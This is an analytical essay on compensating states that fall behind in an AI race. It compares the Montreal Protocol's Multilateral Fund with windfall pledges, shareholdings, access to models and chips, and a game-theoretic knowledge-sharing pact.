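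Zhao and Ortolano, in *The Chinese Government's Role in Implementing Multilateral Environmental Agreements*, describe how Chinese ministries argued over joining the Montreal Protocol. The Ministry of Chemical Industry feared that factories, most of them newly built, would close and that China would have to import substitutes. The State Planning Commission thought the country lacked the money and technology to switch. The Ministry of Light Industry, which supervised refrigerator makers, wanted to join because members of the treaty would not buy refrigerators containing CFCs from a country outside it. The ministries eventually agreed that China would not sign until the treaty guaranteed aid. Chinese delegates proposed an international fund at a meeting in Helsinki in 1989, and China and India lobbied for it together.

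The United States at first opposed a fund because it feared having to pay for every later environmental problem in the same way. When governments created the Multilateral Fund in London in June 1990, they added a clause stating that the fund did not prejudge arrangements for other environmental issues. China ratified the amended treaty a year later, and India and Brazil joined in 1992.

### What the Fund pays for

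Developed countries finance the Fund in proportion to their shares of the United Nations budget, which depend mainly on national income. The founding agreement, the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision II/8*, requires this money to come on top of other aid. Donors may spend up to a fifth of their contributions directly on projects in particular countries.

The Fund must meet "all agreed incremental costs" of complying with the treaty. Incremental costs are the extra costs a country bears because it follows the treaty. They include converting a factory, closing it early or leaving it idle, and paying more for materials. The Ozone Secretariat's rules cover higher running costs only for a transition period. The word "agreed" means that a government cannot set the amount alone. The Ozone Secretariat's *Indicative list of categories of incremental costs* calls for the most cost-effective option, while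 taking care to avoid deindustrialisation and lost exports.

To see how incremental cost is calculated, suppose a refrigerator factory uses 100 tonnes of CFCs a year. New equipment costs $900,000, and the substitute costs $2,000 more per tonne than CFCs. If the Fund covers the higher price for two years, it pays another $400,000. The new equipment saves $100,000 in electricity over the same period, so the incremental cost is $1.2 million, or $12,000 per tonne of annual CFC use eliminated. If the owner doubled the factory's capacity at the same time, the Fund would not pay for the expansion, because the treaty did not require it.

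To get the money, the government first needs an approved country programme, which explains how it will phase out the chemicals and monitor progress. The World Bank or one of three United Nations agencies helps to prepare the project. The Fund's secretariat in Montreal then checks the proposal and can return it for revision. Finally, it goes to the Fund's Executive Committee, which under its original rules had to approve any project costing more than $500,000. At its third meeting, the committee rejected every work programme the agencies had submitted, calling them confusing and overlapping.

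Real projects have cost about the same per tonne as the invented one, or somewhat less. A press release on CSRwire reported that the committee approved $82 million of projects shortly before the 2003–2005 budget period. The projects were meant to eliminate the use of about 9,000 tonnes of ozone-depleting substances and the production of 2,000, which works out at roughly $7,500 a tonne.

### Paying for results

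At first the Fund paid project by project, so a country could get money to convert one factory while building others. China applied to do this with a halon plant in 1996. The rules allowed it, but DeSombre considers it contrary to their spirit. The promise of compensation had also given countries less reason to limit production beforehand, because a country that expanded could expect the Fund to pay for closing the added plants later.

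The committee tightened the rules. It refused to pay for converting or closing plants built after August 1995, and it paid for changes to a production plant only after the country showed that its total use of the chemical was falling. Countries that failed to report their baseline use on time could lose their special treatment under the treaty.

In 1995 the Fund's secretariat also introduced agreements that covered a whole industry. A government received money each year if it had met that year's reduction target. China adopted this approach for halons in 1998, and both production and use fell. By 1999 China had met the treaty's required freeze on CFCs and halons, three years after missing its own voluntary targets. *The Multilateral Fund and China's Compliance with the Montreal Protocol* finds that funding whole industries worked far better than funding single projects because it closed major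 loopholes.

China remained a large recipient. According to an announcement republished by Pick-upau (2011), the committee granted it $265 million to cut its use of hydrochlorofluorocarbons by 2015. These chemicals had replaced CFCs in many products but still harm the ozone layer.

### What the Fund has cost and achieved

The Ozone Secretariat's *Terms of reference for the Interim Multilateral Fund* set a first budget of $160 million, with up to $80 million more "when more countries become Parties to the Protocol". China and India were the countries whose membership mattered most, though the terms did not name them. In December 1992, after both had joined, a British minister told Parliament that the United Kingdom would pay the rest of its share of the "US$240 million fund" (Hansard, 1992).

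The later figures in the table come from the Multilateral Fund's *Pioneering environmental change* and list of budgets, and from the Ozone Secretariat's account of the November 2026 meeting in Kigali. An ODP tonne is a tonne weighted by how much damage the chemical does compared with a common CFC, so one tonne of halon often counts as ten or more ODP tonnes.

| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| Budget for 1991–1993 | $160 million, plus up to $80 million |
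| Budget for 2024–2026 | $965 million |
| Budget for 2027–2029 | $695 million |
| Pledged by donors, 1991–2025 | $5.14 billion |
| Approved for spending, 1991–2025 | $4.49 billion |
| Paid out, 1991–2025 | $3.90 billion |
| Projects approved by June 2026 | 10,584, in 144 countries |
| Production and use phased out since 1991 | 510,094 ODP tonnes |

The Fund has therefore paid out about $7,600 per ODP tonne. This is only a rough cost of protecting the ozone layer, because some of the money now goes towards reducing hydrofluorocarbons, which warm the climate but do not destroy ozone. Countries have phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances worldwide, including reductions that developed countries paid for themselves.

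Donors have been less generous lately. Only $360 million of the 2027–2029 budget is new money, and the other $335 million is left over from earlier years. According to allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026), the treaty's technical panel had estimated the need at between $1.230 billion and $1.692 billion. The agreed total of $695 million is little more than half the lower estimate, but the Ozone Secretariat nevertheless describes the support as adequate.

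In the 1990s, Chinese officials wanted to phase out the chemicals early, partly because they feared that donors would lose interest. In December 1994 the Fund was nearly $10 million short of what it needed for eligible projects, and some experts suspected that donors had slowed their payments once developing countries had joined. But recipients could respond by delaying their own phase-outs. In 1999 Malaysia indicated that it would have to delay its phase-out of CFCs until more money was available.

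### Why the donors did not control the money

The donors, led by the United States, wanted the World Bank to run the Fund. Votes at the Bank depend largely on how much capital each country has contributed, so that arrangement would have left rich countries in charge. Developing countries wanted a new institution that answered to all members of the treaty, and they mostly got it. The Bank could manage projects, but only at the invitation of the Executive Committee and under its authority.

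The Ozone Secretariat's *Terms of reference of the Executive Committee for the Interim Multilateral Fund* give seven seats to developing countries and seven to developed ones. The chair alternates between the two groups every year. If the committee cannot reach consensus, a decision needs a two-thirds majority that includes a majority of each group. When all fourteen members vote, this means at least ten votes, with at least four from each group, so the seven donors cannot pass a proposal with the support of only three recipients. In 2025 China and the United States both had seats, according to the Multilateral Fund.

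Members rarely need these voting rules. In July 2026 delegates heard that a contested committee election might force the first vote in the treaty's 40-year history, according to a meeting report from the Ozone Secretariat. But the rules can still influence a negotiation, because each group knows that the other cannot outvote it.

Developing countries also gained power over the treaty itself. Its members can bring forward the phase-out date for a chemical by a two-thirds vote, and the change binds even those who voted against it. Originally, the supporters also had to account for at least half of the world's consumption, which favoured rich countries. The London amendments replaced this requirement with a majority of developing countries and a majority of developed countries. Developing countries could now block faster deadlines for themselves, and developed countries needed support from some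 of them to change any deadline.

These votes gave recipients a say over the money but did not guarantee that they would receive it. Donors needed some of the recipients' votes to set the Fund's rules or choose its projects. But the donors on the committee could vote down a project, and the recipients could not make them agree to a larger budget or pay on time. The arrangement still protected recipients more than a yearly payment on terms that the donors set alone.

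### The argument over technology

China and India wanted both money and the technology for making substitutes. Private companies owned much of that technology, and Western governments were unwilling to make them give it away. The London amendments therefore called for countries to take every practicable step to transfer it on fair terms, but did not guarantee the transfer. In 1996 China was still saying that it would comply provided it received enough money and the technology it needed.

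Countries also disagreed about how far the Fund should pay for factories that make substitutes. A paper in the Ozone Secretariat's records proposed amending the list of eligible costs on the grounds that the list, which was supposed to be indicative, had "acquired the force of law". A country that can make substitutes depends less on foreign suppliers than one that receives a grant to buy them.

Much of the Fund's money paid for equipment, chemicals and expertise from developed countries, so part of each contribution returned to the donors' industries. This probably made the Fund easier to defend in donor countries, but it did little to reduce the recipients' dependence.

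### Did the money bring them in?

The order of events suggests that the Fund helped bring China and India into the treaty. The 1987 treaty already banned trade in the controlled chemicals with countries outside it, yet both stayed out. GRID-Arendal's *Methodological and Technological issues in Technology Transfer* points out that neither signed until the Fund existed. DeSombre argues that a trade ban could put pressure on countries that only bought CFCs, but countries that made their own could form a separate trading bloc. In an earlier study, DeSombre and Joanne Kauffman called the Fund a "partial success story". Zhao and Ortolano consider the Fund the main reason China complied, alongside the country's wish to look responsible and its environment agency's interest in gaining more authority.

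The economist Scott Barrett puts more weight on enforcement. His *Negotiating the Next Climate Change Treaty* (2009) credits the Montreal Protocol's success to credible sanctions and well-designed ways of making countries comply. Without a penalty for staying out, a country could benefit from a healthier ozone layer while still selling CFCs. His *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (2008) therefore argues that a climate treaty must enforce participation as well as compliance. According to the publisher Routledge's summary, a book on the Protocol's trade rules similarly concludes that they helped significantly to attract members.

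China was more exposed to trade bans than DeSombre suggests. According to Zhao and Ortolano, it imported 40% of the CFCs it used in 1991, and the ministries considering membership were preoccupied with trade. The timing is also less clear than it looks, because the bans were only starting to take effect when governments created the Fund. India faced both pressures too. According to Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail*, it joined as its potential market shrank and members promised to help pay for the phase-out.

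The money and the trade bans probably strengthened each other. Without the Fund, China and India might have supplied CFCs to every country that disliked the treaty. Once they had joined, countries still outside the treaty had few places to buy from. A payment alone might have cost much more, since both countries could have held out for a better offer without losing any trade.

Substitutes for CFCs made the deal affordable, and companies developed them because regulation guaranteed customers. The American chemical company DuPont had stopped looking for most of them around 1980 and resumed only in 1986, when international limits seemed likely. Many of the new chemicals sold for five to ten times the price of CFCs, but American taxes on CFCs narrowed the gap. When governments met in London, some substitutes were already on sale at competitive prices, so donors could see that the bill would be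 manageable.

Even admirers of the treaty doubt that other treaties can copy it. Pfluger (2010), in *Why the Montreal Protocol Is Not a Template for Multilateral Environmental Agreements*, attributes its success to the negotiations that produced the Fund and the guidelines on technology, but denies that the treaty is a general model. DeSombre calls the case "remarkably particular", because it involved a few man-made chemicals with limited uses and companies that could profit from replacing them.

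### Which of these conditions an AI race shares

| What made payment sufficient | The ozone treaty | An AI race |
|---|---|---|
| A measurable cost | Engineers could price each factory's conversion | Partly shared: the parties could price idle chips and cancelled data centres, but not a lost chance of winning |
| A replaceable product | New chemicals kept refrigerators cold | Partly shared: less advanced AI could do many civilian jobs, but might not defend a country against the leader's best system |
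| No threat of subjugation | Giving up CFCs left a country no easier to conquer | Not shared if the winner could gain a decisive strategic advantage |
| Compliance that others can check | Inspectors could visit factories, and scientists could sample the air | Partly shared: large data centres are hard to hide, but better software is not |
| A penalty for refusing | Members stopped trading with outsiders | Partly shared: the leader can withhold chips, but this also encourages rivals to make their own |
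| Lasting leverage for recipients | They could delay their phase-out if donors paid too little | Doubtful after an intelligence explosion, when the winner might no longer need them |

Such a modest formula was enough because there was no threat of subjugation. Rich countries profited from selling ozone-safe equipment, but those profits gave them no new way to attack China. Beijing therefore had little reason to mind that others gained more from the deal, and nobody had to work out what its security was worth. An offer that covered only the incremental costs of leaving an AI race would pay for the data centres but not for the loss of security, which a frightened government cares about most.

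Checking compliance would also be harder for AI. At the 2026 meeting in Kigali, governments discussed a gap between reported emissions of HFC-23, a powerful greenhouse gas, and the amount scientists observe in the atmosphere. They knew about the gap because the gas mixes into air that anyone can sample. A secret training run leaves no such trace, so an AI fund would depend much more on inspectors getting into the right buildings.

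The model fits middle powers better than it fits China. Most of them do not expect to win the race, and some might agree to inspections or limits on their data centres if somebody covered the cost. An incremental-cost fund would also be cheaper than proposals to give countries a share of AI profits, because it would pay only for what each country gave up. It could compensate owners for idle chips much as the Multilateral Fund does for idle factories. But it would need a cut-off date earlier than the first public talk of payment, or countries might build data centres to be paid for closing them.

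## Offers of money: windfall pledges, shares and dividends

Most proposals for sharing AI wealth would pay countries part of what the winner gains, whereas the Montreal Protocol's fund paid them for what they gave up. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019) proposes that AI companies promise to give away part of any extremely large profits. Under the model in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025), people and governments around the world could buy shares in the companies developing AGI. Plan A, the US-China agreement in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, would give other countries benefits and a share of future AI wealth, but little or no voting power.

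| | Windfall Clause | Open Global Investment | Plan A, for third countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays? | The AI company | The company pays dividends, but investors first have to buy the shares | Presumably the United States and China, or their companies |
| What triggers payment? | Yearly profits above 0.1% of world output | A dividend, or the sale of shares that have gained value | Joining the agreement and following its rules |
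| Can the giver revoke it? | Only by breaking a contract, but it may be able to hide profits | The company can skip dividends, and its government can tax or seize the shares | Probably, except for data centres already on the recipient's territory |
| Does it carry votes? | No | Yes, though some shares carry far more than others | Hardly any |
| Which fears does it answer? | Income | Income, and independent decision-making if the votes count | Income, and sovereignty in part |

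### Why offer money?

Money, unlike a veto, is easy to divide. Negotiators who can't agree on whether to share 5% or 10% of profits can settle on 7%. Payments can also start before anyone has won, which lets the trailing side see whether the leader keeps its word. O'Keefe and colleagues propose that companies make small payments as they approach enormous profits, partly to test whether the arrangement works.

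A payout is also less dangerous to share than a copy of a powerful model, because nobody can use money directly to design a biological weapon, as they might use a model. The recipient could still spend the money on chips or weapons, so the parties might need to agree on limits.

### How the Windfall Clause works

The clause resembles an income tax whose brackets are set as percentages of world output. A company owes nothing on profits up to 0.1% of world output, 1% on profits between 0.1% and 1%, 20% on those between 1% and 10%, and 50% on anything higher.

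O'Keefe and colleagues give the example of a company that earns $5 trillion in 2060, when world output is $268 trillion.

| Bracket, as a share of world output | Profit in the bracket | Rate | Amount owed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% to 0.1% | $268 billion | 0% | $0 |
| 0.1% to 1% | $2,412 billion | 1% | $24.12 billion |
| 1% to 10% | $2,320 billion | 20% | $464 billion |
| Total | $5,000 billion | | $488.12 billion |

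The company would give away just under 10% of its profits. If its profits reached a tenth of world output, it would give away about 18%, and if they reached half of world output, about 44%.

At the lower end, the clause would do little to calm a race. Bova, Müller and Harack calculated that a pledge would cut enmity from 0.5 to 0.28 if the winner gave away half the prize. By the same method, giving away just under 10% would cut it only to 0.46. The clause is also meant to benefit humanity as a whole, so a defeated rival might receive very little. To use it as compensation, the parties would have to raise the rates and reserve part of the money for the loser.

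The main attraction of a windfall pledge is that companies can make it while it is still cheap. Suppose a company in 2019 had a 1% chance of earning windfall profits by 2060, after which it would owe $488 billion every year. O'Keefe and colleagues put the expected cost in 2019 at about $650 million, although their discount rate of 10% seems to imply about $1 billion. A large company could afford either sum. But a company with a 50% chance of winning would face an expected cost fifty times as high, so the pledge becomes harder to obtain as the race nears its end.

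O'Keefe and colleagues think American law would allow the pledge, because courts judge a company's gifts by what its managers could expect at the time. They compare it to the stock options that Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg in 2005, which looked reasonable then and later brought him more than $5.3 billion. A promise to pay a competitor to stop would be a commercial deal rather than a gift, so this argument might not apply, and competition law might forbid it.

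### Buying shares in the winner

Bostrom describes Open Global Investment as an improved version of the present system, in which private companies develop AI under government regulation. In his main example, a single American company sells shares to people and governments worldwide, including America's rivals. Each country could own up to perhaps 20% of the company. Charities and sovereign wealth funds, which invest on behalf of states, could buy shares for people too poor to buy their own. Bostrom points out that a project owned by the US government would exclude 95.8% of the world's population.

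Permission to buy shares in the leader is more like insurance than a gift, because the buyer has to pay for the shares, which gain value if the leader wins. A trailing state could protect its income by buying them, but to compensate that state, the leader would have to give it shares or sell them below the market price. Two companies could also swap shares before the outcome was known. If each gave the other 20% of its stock, the loser would own a fifth of the winner.

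A rival that owns shares can also keep racing. In the earlier worked example, compensation had to raise the value of defeat to 0.37 if the leader paid its rival only for stopping, but to about 0.62 if it paid whether or not the rival stopped. Ordinary shares are the second, more expensive kind of offer. Bostrom accepts that rivals might invest heavily in American companies, trust the United States to respect their property, and still run their own AI programmes. He thinks shares might make them race less urgently, and might persuade them to stop if it became overwhelmingly clear that racing was extremely dangerous.

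He would let anyone buy the basic shares, but only citizens of countries that accepted a framework for responsible AI could buy shares with more votes.

Open investment might even speed up the leader by giving it more capital. One reader of Bostrom's paper suggested that governments buy only existing shares on the stock market, so their money would go to the previous owners instead of the company. This would avoid most of the problem, although strong demand could still push up the share price and make it easier for the company to raise money later.

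### Shares without votes

A share usually entitles its owner to part of the profits and a vote on who runs the company, but companies can separate the two. Alphabet, which owns Google and DeepMind, has three classes of shares. Class A shares carry one vote each. Class B shares, which belong mostly to the founders and do not trade on the stock market, carry ten, and Class C shares carry none. A government that bought a tenth of Alphabet entirely in Class C shares would receive a tenth of the dividends but could not vote for directors.

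Bostrom's example has three classes of shares, which carry 1, 10 and 1,000 votes per share. Suppose a company has 1,000 shares, of which 900 carry one vote, 90 carry ten and 10 carry 1,000, for a total of 11,800 votes. A country that owns 200 of the one-vote shares has a fifth of the company but only 1.7% of the votes. The holders of the ten 1,000-vote shares own 1% of the company and control 85% of the votes.

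Investors can also lose their votes by holding shares through an intermediary. Another reader of Bostrom's paper had turned down an invitation to Anthropic's first funding round. The reader recalled that small investors would have held their stakes through a special-purpose vehicle, a company set up to hold shares for a group, and that its manager would have cast all the votes. That round valued Anthropic at $1 billion, and by August 2025 Anthropic was planning a round at $170 billion. A small investor in the first round could have become rich without having a say in how Anthropic developed AI.

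American security rules could have the same effect on a Chinese stake. The US government can block foreign purchases of sensitive companies, cap foreign ownership, or restrict foreign investors' votes and access to information. It might well let China receive dividends but not help choose the directors.

### What Plan A offers everyone else

Other countries join Plan A after the United States and China agree to it. Astral Codex Ten, whose author contributed to the scenario, calls them "sort-of-but-not-really-voting observers". In return for following the rules, they get data centres on their territory, access to the AIs and a share of future AI wealth. GovAI's *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* likewise lists participation in common safety standards as one reason a leading state might share benefits.

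Astral Codex Ten considers these benefits a "nice gesture" that isn't strictly necessary, because no other country can do much with AI. Such a country has little power to insist on payment. The blog's account of the plan gives no figures for the observers' share, though it does for a citizen's dividend that voters adopt when AI takes their jobs. That dividend rises from $25,000 a person in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035, after adjusting for falling prices. South Korea, which makes chips that AI companies need, could reasonably demand a written percentage before joining.

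The observers' influence over the rules is equally vague. The critique *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* quotes the scenario as saying that countries ban training practices considered unsafe by "a majority of nations (weighted by bargaining clout)". Suppose the United States has 45% of the clout, China 40% and everyone else 15%. The other countries could then affect the outcome only when the two powers disagree, and China would win only if countries with more than two-thirds of that 15% sided with it. The critique doubts that either power would let other countries break ties. The plan's designers replied that even this loose arrangement would be better than the present situation, and that they would welcome a more specific procedure.

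Plan A may also fail before it pays out much. Friedman reports that its designers see about a 48% chance that the agreement will collapse or be seriously impaired within ten years. If payments stopped then, a country should value a payment due in the tenth year at only about half its face value. Data centres on the country's territory would be a safer reward, since it could seize them if the agreement broke down. But the plan would put some data centres in third countries partly to let a rival destroy them without starting a world war, so the hosts would take on a new risk of attack as well as earning income.

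### Dividends and wealth funds

A wealth fund collects money or shares and pays the proceeds to a government or its citizens. In 2026 South Korea's presidential policy chief floated an "AI dividend" to give citizens part of the gains from the country's AI and chip industries, according to The National (2026). The proposal caused fierce debate. It would pay only Koreans, so it would not compensate countries that had fallen behind South Korea.

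To compensate a trailing state, a fund has to pay people abroad. In *The Missing Institution*, Yelizarova, a founding researcher of the Windfall Trust, proposes a global dividend system to share concentrated AI wealth. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* proposes giving shares to non-member countries "in good standing" and excluding countries not in good standing from any AI-related trade. A country that lost its good standing might therefore lose its income from the shares and its AI-related trade at the same time.

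The US government has been acquiring shares in companies that supply the AI industry. Data & Society (2026) criticises these purchases as part of an extraordinary use of federal power for political ends. Public ownership could pay for a wealth fund, but could also make it easier for a government to take control. Bostrom notes that a "golden share", which gives its holder a veto or the right to make certain decisions, can amount to a mild form of nationalisation if a government owns it.

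### How the money could disappear

A company can reduce its profits without breaking a promise to share them. If the company in the Windfall Clause example spent an extra $3 trillion on research, its profits would fall to $2 trillion and the amount it owed would fall from $488 billion to about $17 billion. A company in an AI race has a strong reason to spend its income this way, so the loser might receive the least when the winner's lead was growing fastest. O'Keefe and colleagues worry about loopholes, creative accounting and outright refusal to pay, and they think careful drafting would solve only part of the problem.

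Basing payments on compute may be safer than basing them on profits, because large data centres are harder to hide. Plan A also ties its citizen's dividend to compute, but it does so because the prices of most other things would be falling fast.

Governments may take the money before it reaches foreigners. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest releasing companies from the windfall clause if the combined burden of the clause and taxes becomes too heavy. That would protect the companies, but it would also let the leader's government cut payments abroad by raising taxes at home.

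Shareholders face the same danger. If a foreign fund owns 10% of a company that earns $5 trillion and pays out everything left after tax, the fund receives $395 billion at a tax rate of 21% but $200 billion at 60%. Bostrom considers higher taxes on enormous gains compatible with his proposal unless they approach 100%, which would amount to confiscation. He acknowledges that other countries might prefer a jointly owned project whose profits the United States could not tax.

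A government could also seize the company, especially if voters blamed it for mass unemployment or the army considered it essential. Bostrom argues that shares would still be safer than a treaty. The US Constitution requires compensation when the government takes property, and foreign shareholders can sue for it in American courts, whereas Congress can override a treaty by passing a later law. Informal agreements are weaker still. Roosevelt and Churchill agreed in writing to continue their cooperation on atomic energy after the Second World War, but in 1946 the United States cut Britain off from the technology they had developed together.

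Bostrom suggests making seizure harder by moving some data centres and model weights abroad. Several foreign countries could also hold cryptographic keys that would let them shut down the American data centres if enough of them agreed. He hopes politicians and rich investors who owned shares would oppose confiscation to protect their own money. These measures seem more useful against a greedy government than a frightened one. American presidents can already freeze foreign assets in a national security crisis, so a rival's shares would be least secure when its relations with the United States were worst.

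Compensation after a seizure may not replace what the owner lost. The United States took the Black Hills from the Sioux in 1876–77, in breach of a treaty. In 1980 the Supreme Court ruled the taking illegal and awarded them about $100 million. The Sioux have refused the money, which has since grown to around $2 billion, because they want the land back. A state that gave up its AI programme for shares, and then lost the shares, might also find that compensation did not restore its position.

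### Would shareholders matter when it counted?

Even voting shares might be of little use during an intelligence explosion. Shareholders usually vote once a year, and if research ran at ten times its normal speed, ten years of progress would happen between meetings. Bostrom expects that if AI advanced very fast, much would depend on the judgement and values of the few people in charge. He suggests closer links between the company and its government, but these would do little for shareholders abroad.

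Some of Bostrom's readers doubted that ordinary shareholders would be protected. One warned that the people who built a superintelligence could make it favour them over the other owners. Bostrom replied that officials and charity executives also abuse their positions, so critics would need to show that companies are worse. This is a fair defence of companies when the alternative is a government project, but it gives a trailing state no reason to trust either.

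Another reader objected to rewarding founders and early investors who, in that reader's view, had made a catastrophe more likely. Bostrom answered that society should be reluctant to confiscate the gains of people who invested under the existing rules, and that governments could tax the largest fortunes more heavily. A rival state that held shares would depend on the same reluctance to confiscate gains.

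When a reader asked whether the model could work in China, where investors have weaker legal protection, Bostrom replied that a Chinese version would by definition include reliable protection for foreigners. He argued that weak property rights would make such a version less likely but no less desirable. But if a Chinese company pulled ahead, the United States would first have to decide whether it could believe the promise to protect foreign investors.

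Bostrom also rejected the charge that his model lets companies do whatever they like. He argued that it provides two chances to stop a dangerous system, because either the company or its government can refuse to proceed, whereas only the government could stop a state-run project. Foreign shareholders would benefit if either one were cautious. But if both wanted to go ahead, a country with 1.7% of the votes could not stop them, even if it owned a fifth of the company.

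## Offers of access: models, chips and know-how

An offer of access lets the trailing side use the leader's models, buy its chips or learn its methods. Shares in the winner would give the trailing side part of the profits from advanced AI but no right to use it. Access lies between wealth and control because it makes the recipient more capable without giving it a say over what the leader does next. For example, a country with the leader's best model could design medicines, protect its banks from hackers or speed up its own AI research, but it could not stop the leader from training a stronger model.

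Money is a poor substitute for access if the leader refuses to sell its best model and newest chips, as it may during a race. Access can also reduce some security threats directly, for instance by letting a state find weaknesses in its own software before an attacker does.

### What the giver has to choose

The leader first has to decide whether to offer an online service or the model weights. With an online service, the model stays on the leader's servers, so the leader can refuse dangerous requests, limit use or cut the connection. A recipient with the weights can retrain the model, remove its safeguards and run as many copies as its chips allow. It can also pass the weights on, which would spread any dangerous abilities the model has.

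Access to an older model gives the recipient less power than access to the current one, and how much less depends on how fast AI is progressing. A six-month delay may be tolerable at an ordinary pace, but during an intelligence explosion it could leave the recipient far behind. The recipient would therefore do better to negotiate a limit on how much less capable its model can be than the current one, rather than a limit on the model's age.

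Giving a rival chips for running models could also help it build better AI, even if those chips are less suited to training. Training a leading model takes a huge number of chips with very fast connections between them, while running one takes far fewer, so a leader might offer chips suited to running models in the hope that its rival could use AI but not improve it. GovAI points out that models solve mathematics and reasoning problems better when they have more compute while running. Once AI can do AI research, chips that run models will also let a country do more of that research.

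Monitoring helps the leader detect misuse, but it exposes the recipient's secrets. A hospital might accept this, but an army would be very unlikely to send its war plans to a rival's servers. Monitored access is therefore much better at raising income than at calming fears of attack. Private use on the recipient's own machines could serve both purposes, but the leader would have to trust the recipient not to misuse it.

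The leader also has to decide whether to keep the ability to withdraw access. Suppose it has 10 million advanced chips and the trailing side has 2 million, a ratio of five to one. If the leader rents out 1 million of its chips over the internet, the ratio falls to three to one, but it returns to five to one as soon as the leader cuts the connection. If the leader ships the chips instead, the change lasts until the chips wear out or become obsolete. Know-how lasts longer still, because the leader can't take back what the recipient's engineers have learned.

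### Sharing resources, access or proceeds

Claire Dennis, Sam Manning and colleagues compared three ways to share the benefits of AI for GovAI. A leading country can share the resources for building AI, such as compute, data, training methods and skilled people. It can also share access to finished systems or the financial proceeds. The comparison is mainly about low- and middle-income countries, but much of it also applies to a trailing side in a race.

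Money can go straight to the people who need it most, while models, chips and know-how help AI developers first and other citizens later. But these resources do more than money for a country that wants to build its own AI systems and depend less on foreign ones. They are also harder to use, because a country may need power lines, internet cables and good jobs for engineers before it can benefit from free compute. Only 37% of people in sub-Saharan Africa were online in 2023, and only about a fifth of the AI researchers trained in India in 2022 reportedly stayed there.

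Leading states value chips too highly to give many away, so GovAI considers two other arrangements more realistic. Several countries could pay for a shared pool of compute, much as European states paid for the particle physics laboratory CERN. Alternatively, a government or company could subsidise compute that developers rent over the internet. Because the provider can increase, reduce or withdraw rented compute as needed, it is safer for the giver but less reliable for the recipient.

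GovAI warns that a recipient that plans around benefits could end up more vulnerable than before if the giver withdraws them. The giver can do similar harm by requiring the recipient to use only the giver's cloud services or to promise not to develop competing models. A leader in a race would want that promise from a rival, so it would have to compensate the rival for the resulting dependence.

Sharing technology can also make a race worse, because a laggard that catches up has a better chance of winning and more reason to try. Some know-how can be shared without this problem. The United States gives other governments, including China's, data on objects in orbit to prevent satellite collisions. Methods for preventing AI accidents might be similarly easy to share, although they would do little to compensate a state for giving up the race.

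### Chips for Peace

*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) proposes an international agreement that trades access for safety rules. Members would commit to regulating their most advanced AI to prevent catastrophes, sharing its benefits widely, and keeping dangerous systems from non-member countries.

Shared benefits compensate countries for following the safety rules, and export controls stop outsiders from undercutting those rules. Inspectors from an international body and experts from other member states would check compliance. A country that broke the rules could be expelled and lose its supply of advanced chips and models. The United States and its allies could make this threat because, according to O'Keefe, they contributed more than 90% of the value of the chip supply chain.

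Recipients would help design the package and could choose among subsidised models, support for adapting them to local needs, reserved compute, training and cash. O'Keefe warns that a recipient might leave the agreement and keep the chips and model weights. An offer therefore has to make the recipient stronger without letting it profit from leaving. These aims conflict because the leader cannot threaten to cut off a recipient that can run everything without it.

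The United States offered a similar trade in its January 2025 limits on chip exports. Most countries could each obtain roughly 50,000 advanced chips through 2027, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). A country could double its limit by reaching an agreement with the United States, and companies could get more chips by making verifiable security commitments. The United States dropped the limits within months, before it was clear whether the trade would work.

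JOLT Digest published the objection that the United States might gain little from sharing its best technology, since recipients could exploit it and give nothing in return. O'Keefe answers that the leader gets common safety rules and export controls. This answer is more convincing for middle powers than for China, which is building its own chip industry. If China succeeds, it will have less to gain from joining and less to fear from expulsion. O'Keefe leaves open whether non-democracies could join.

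### Giving up one technology in return for another

In *The IAEA Solution* (2022), Eoghan Stafford and Robert Trager model a more direct bargain between two rival states. Both states start with some ordinary AI knowledge, and the leader has more. Somewhere ahead lies transformative AI, a breakthrough that decides the race, but neither state knows how much knowledge it requires. The game proceeds in rounds:

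1. Each state decides whether to pay for research.
2. A state that does research may make a discovery, cause an accident that harms both states, or do both.
3. If a discovery turns out to be the breakthrough, the race is over.
4. At the end of each round, the state with more knowledge decides how much of it to share.

The two states split the benefit of any knowledge they both have, while a state keeps the whole benefit of knowledge that only it has. After the breakthrough, the winner receives a gain in every round and the loser suffers a loss.

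Under the pact, the laggard does no research. Whenever the leader makes a discovery, it gives the laggard one older piece of knowledge, so the gap between them stays the same. Before the breakthrough, the laggard gains knowledge without paying for research, and the leader no longer has to worry about being overtaken. Both suffer fewer accidents because only one of them is experimenting. If the leader withholds knowledge or the laggard does any research, the pact ends for good and the race resumes.

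Whether both states accept the pact depends on the gap between them. In one of the paper's examples, research produces a discovery 40% of the time, and each discovery at the frontier has a 10% chance of being the breakthrough. After the breakthrough, the winner gains 1 in every round and the loser loses 4. The table combines the paper's results with the laggard's chance of winning an open race, which follows from the model's rules.

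| Discoveries behind | Laggard's chance in an open race | Does the laggard accept? | Does the leader accept? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | No | Yes |
| 2 | 24% | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | 17% | Yes | No |

A leader can persuade a laggard to stop racing by sharing AI knowledge, but only when the gap between them is neither too small nor too large. Stafford and Trager call this the Goldilocks effect. A laggard that is close behind prefers to gamble on winning. One that is far behind would gladly take the deal, but the leader is no longer worried enough to offer it. The effect does not always apply. If ordinary AI knowledge brings only small benefits, a laggard that is far enough behind gives up without being offered anything. If the benefits are too large, the deal fails whatever the gap, because each state gains too much by breaking it.

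Higher stakes can make the pact easier to reach. When the penalty for losing in the example falls from 4 to 1, the laggard accepts the pact at every gap, but the leader always refuses because it has less to fear from losing. Making defeat milder for everyone could therefore give the laggard less reason to race but also remove the leader's reason to share.

### Why sharing knowledge can enforce itself

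A pact is self-enforcing when each side keeps it because breaking it would leave that side worse off. Sharing knowledge can make a pact self-enforcing because it keeps the laggard close enough to restart the race, and the leader keeps sharing because it knows this.

Payments can fail because the leader pulls further ahead while it pays. Suppose the leader would stop paying once it was five discoveries ahead, because the laggard would then have no hope of catching up. The laggard, foreseeing this, would return to the race when the gap reached four. The leader can foresee that too, so it would stop paying at three. The same reasoning applies at every smaller gap, so the two sides never make a deal. This happens when ordinary discoveries come quickly but the breakthrough is probably far away. In other cases payments work, including some in which sharing knowledge does not.

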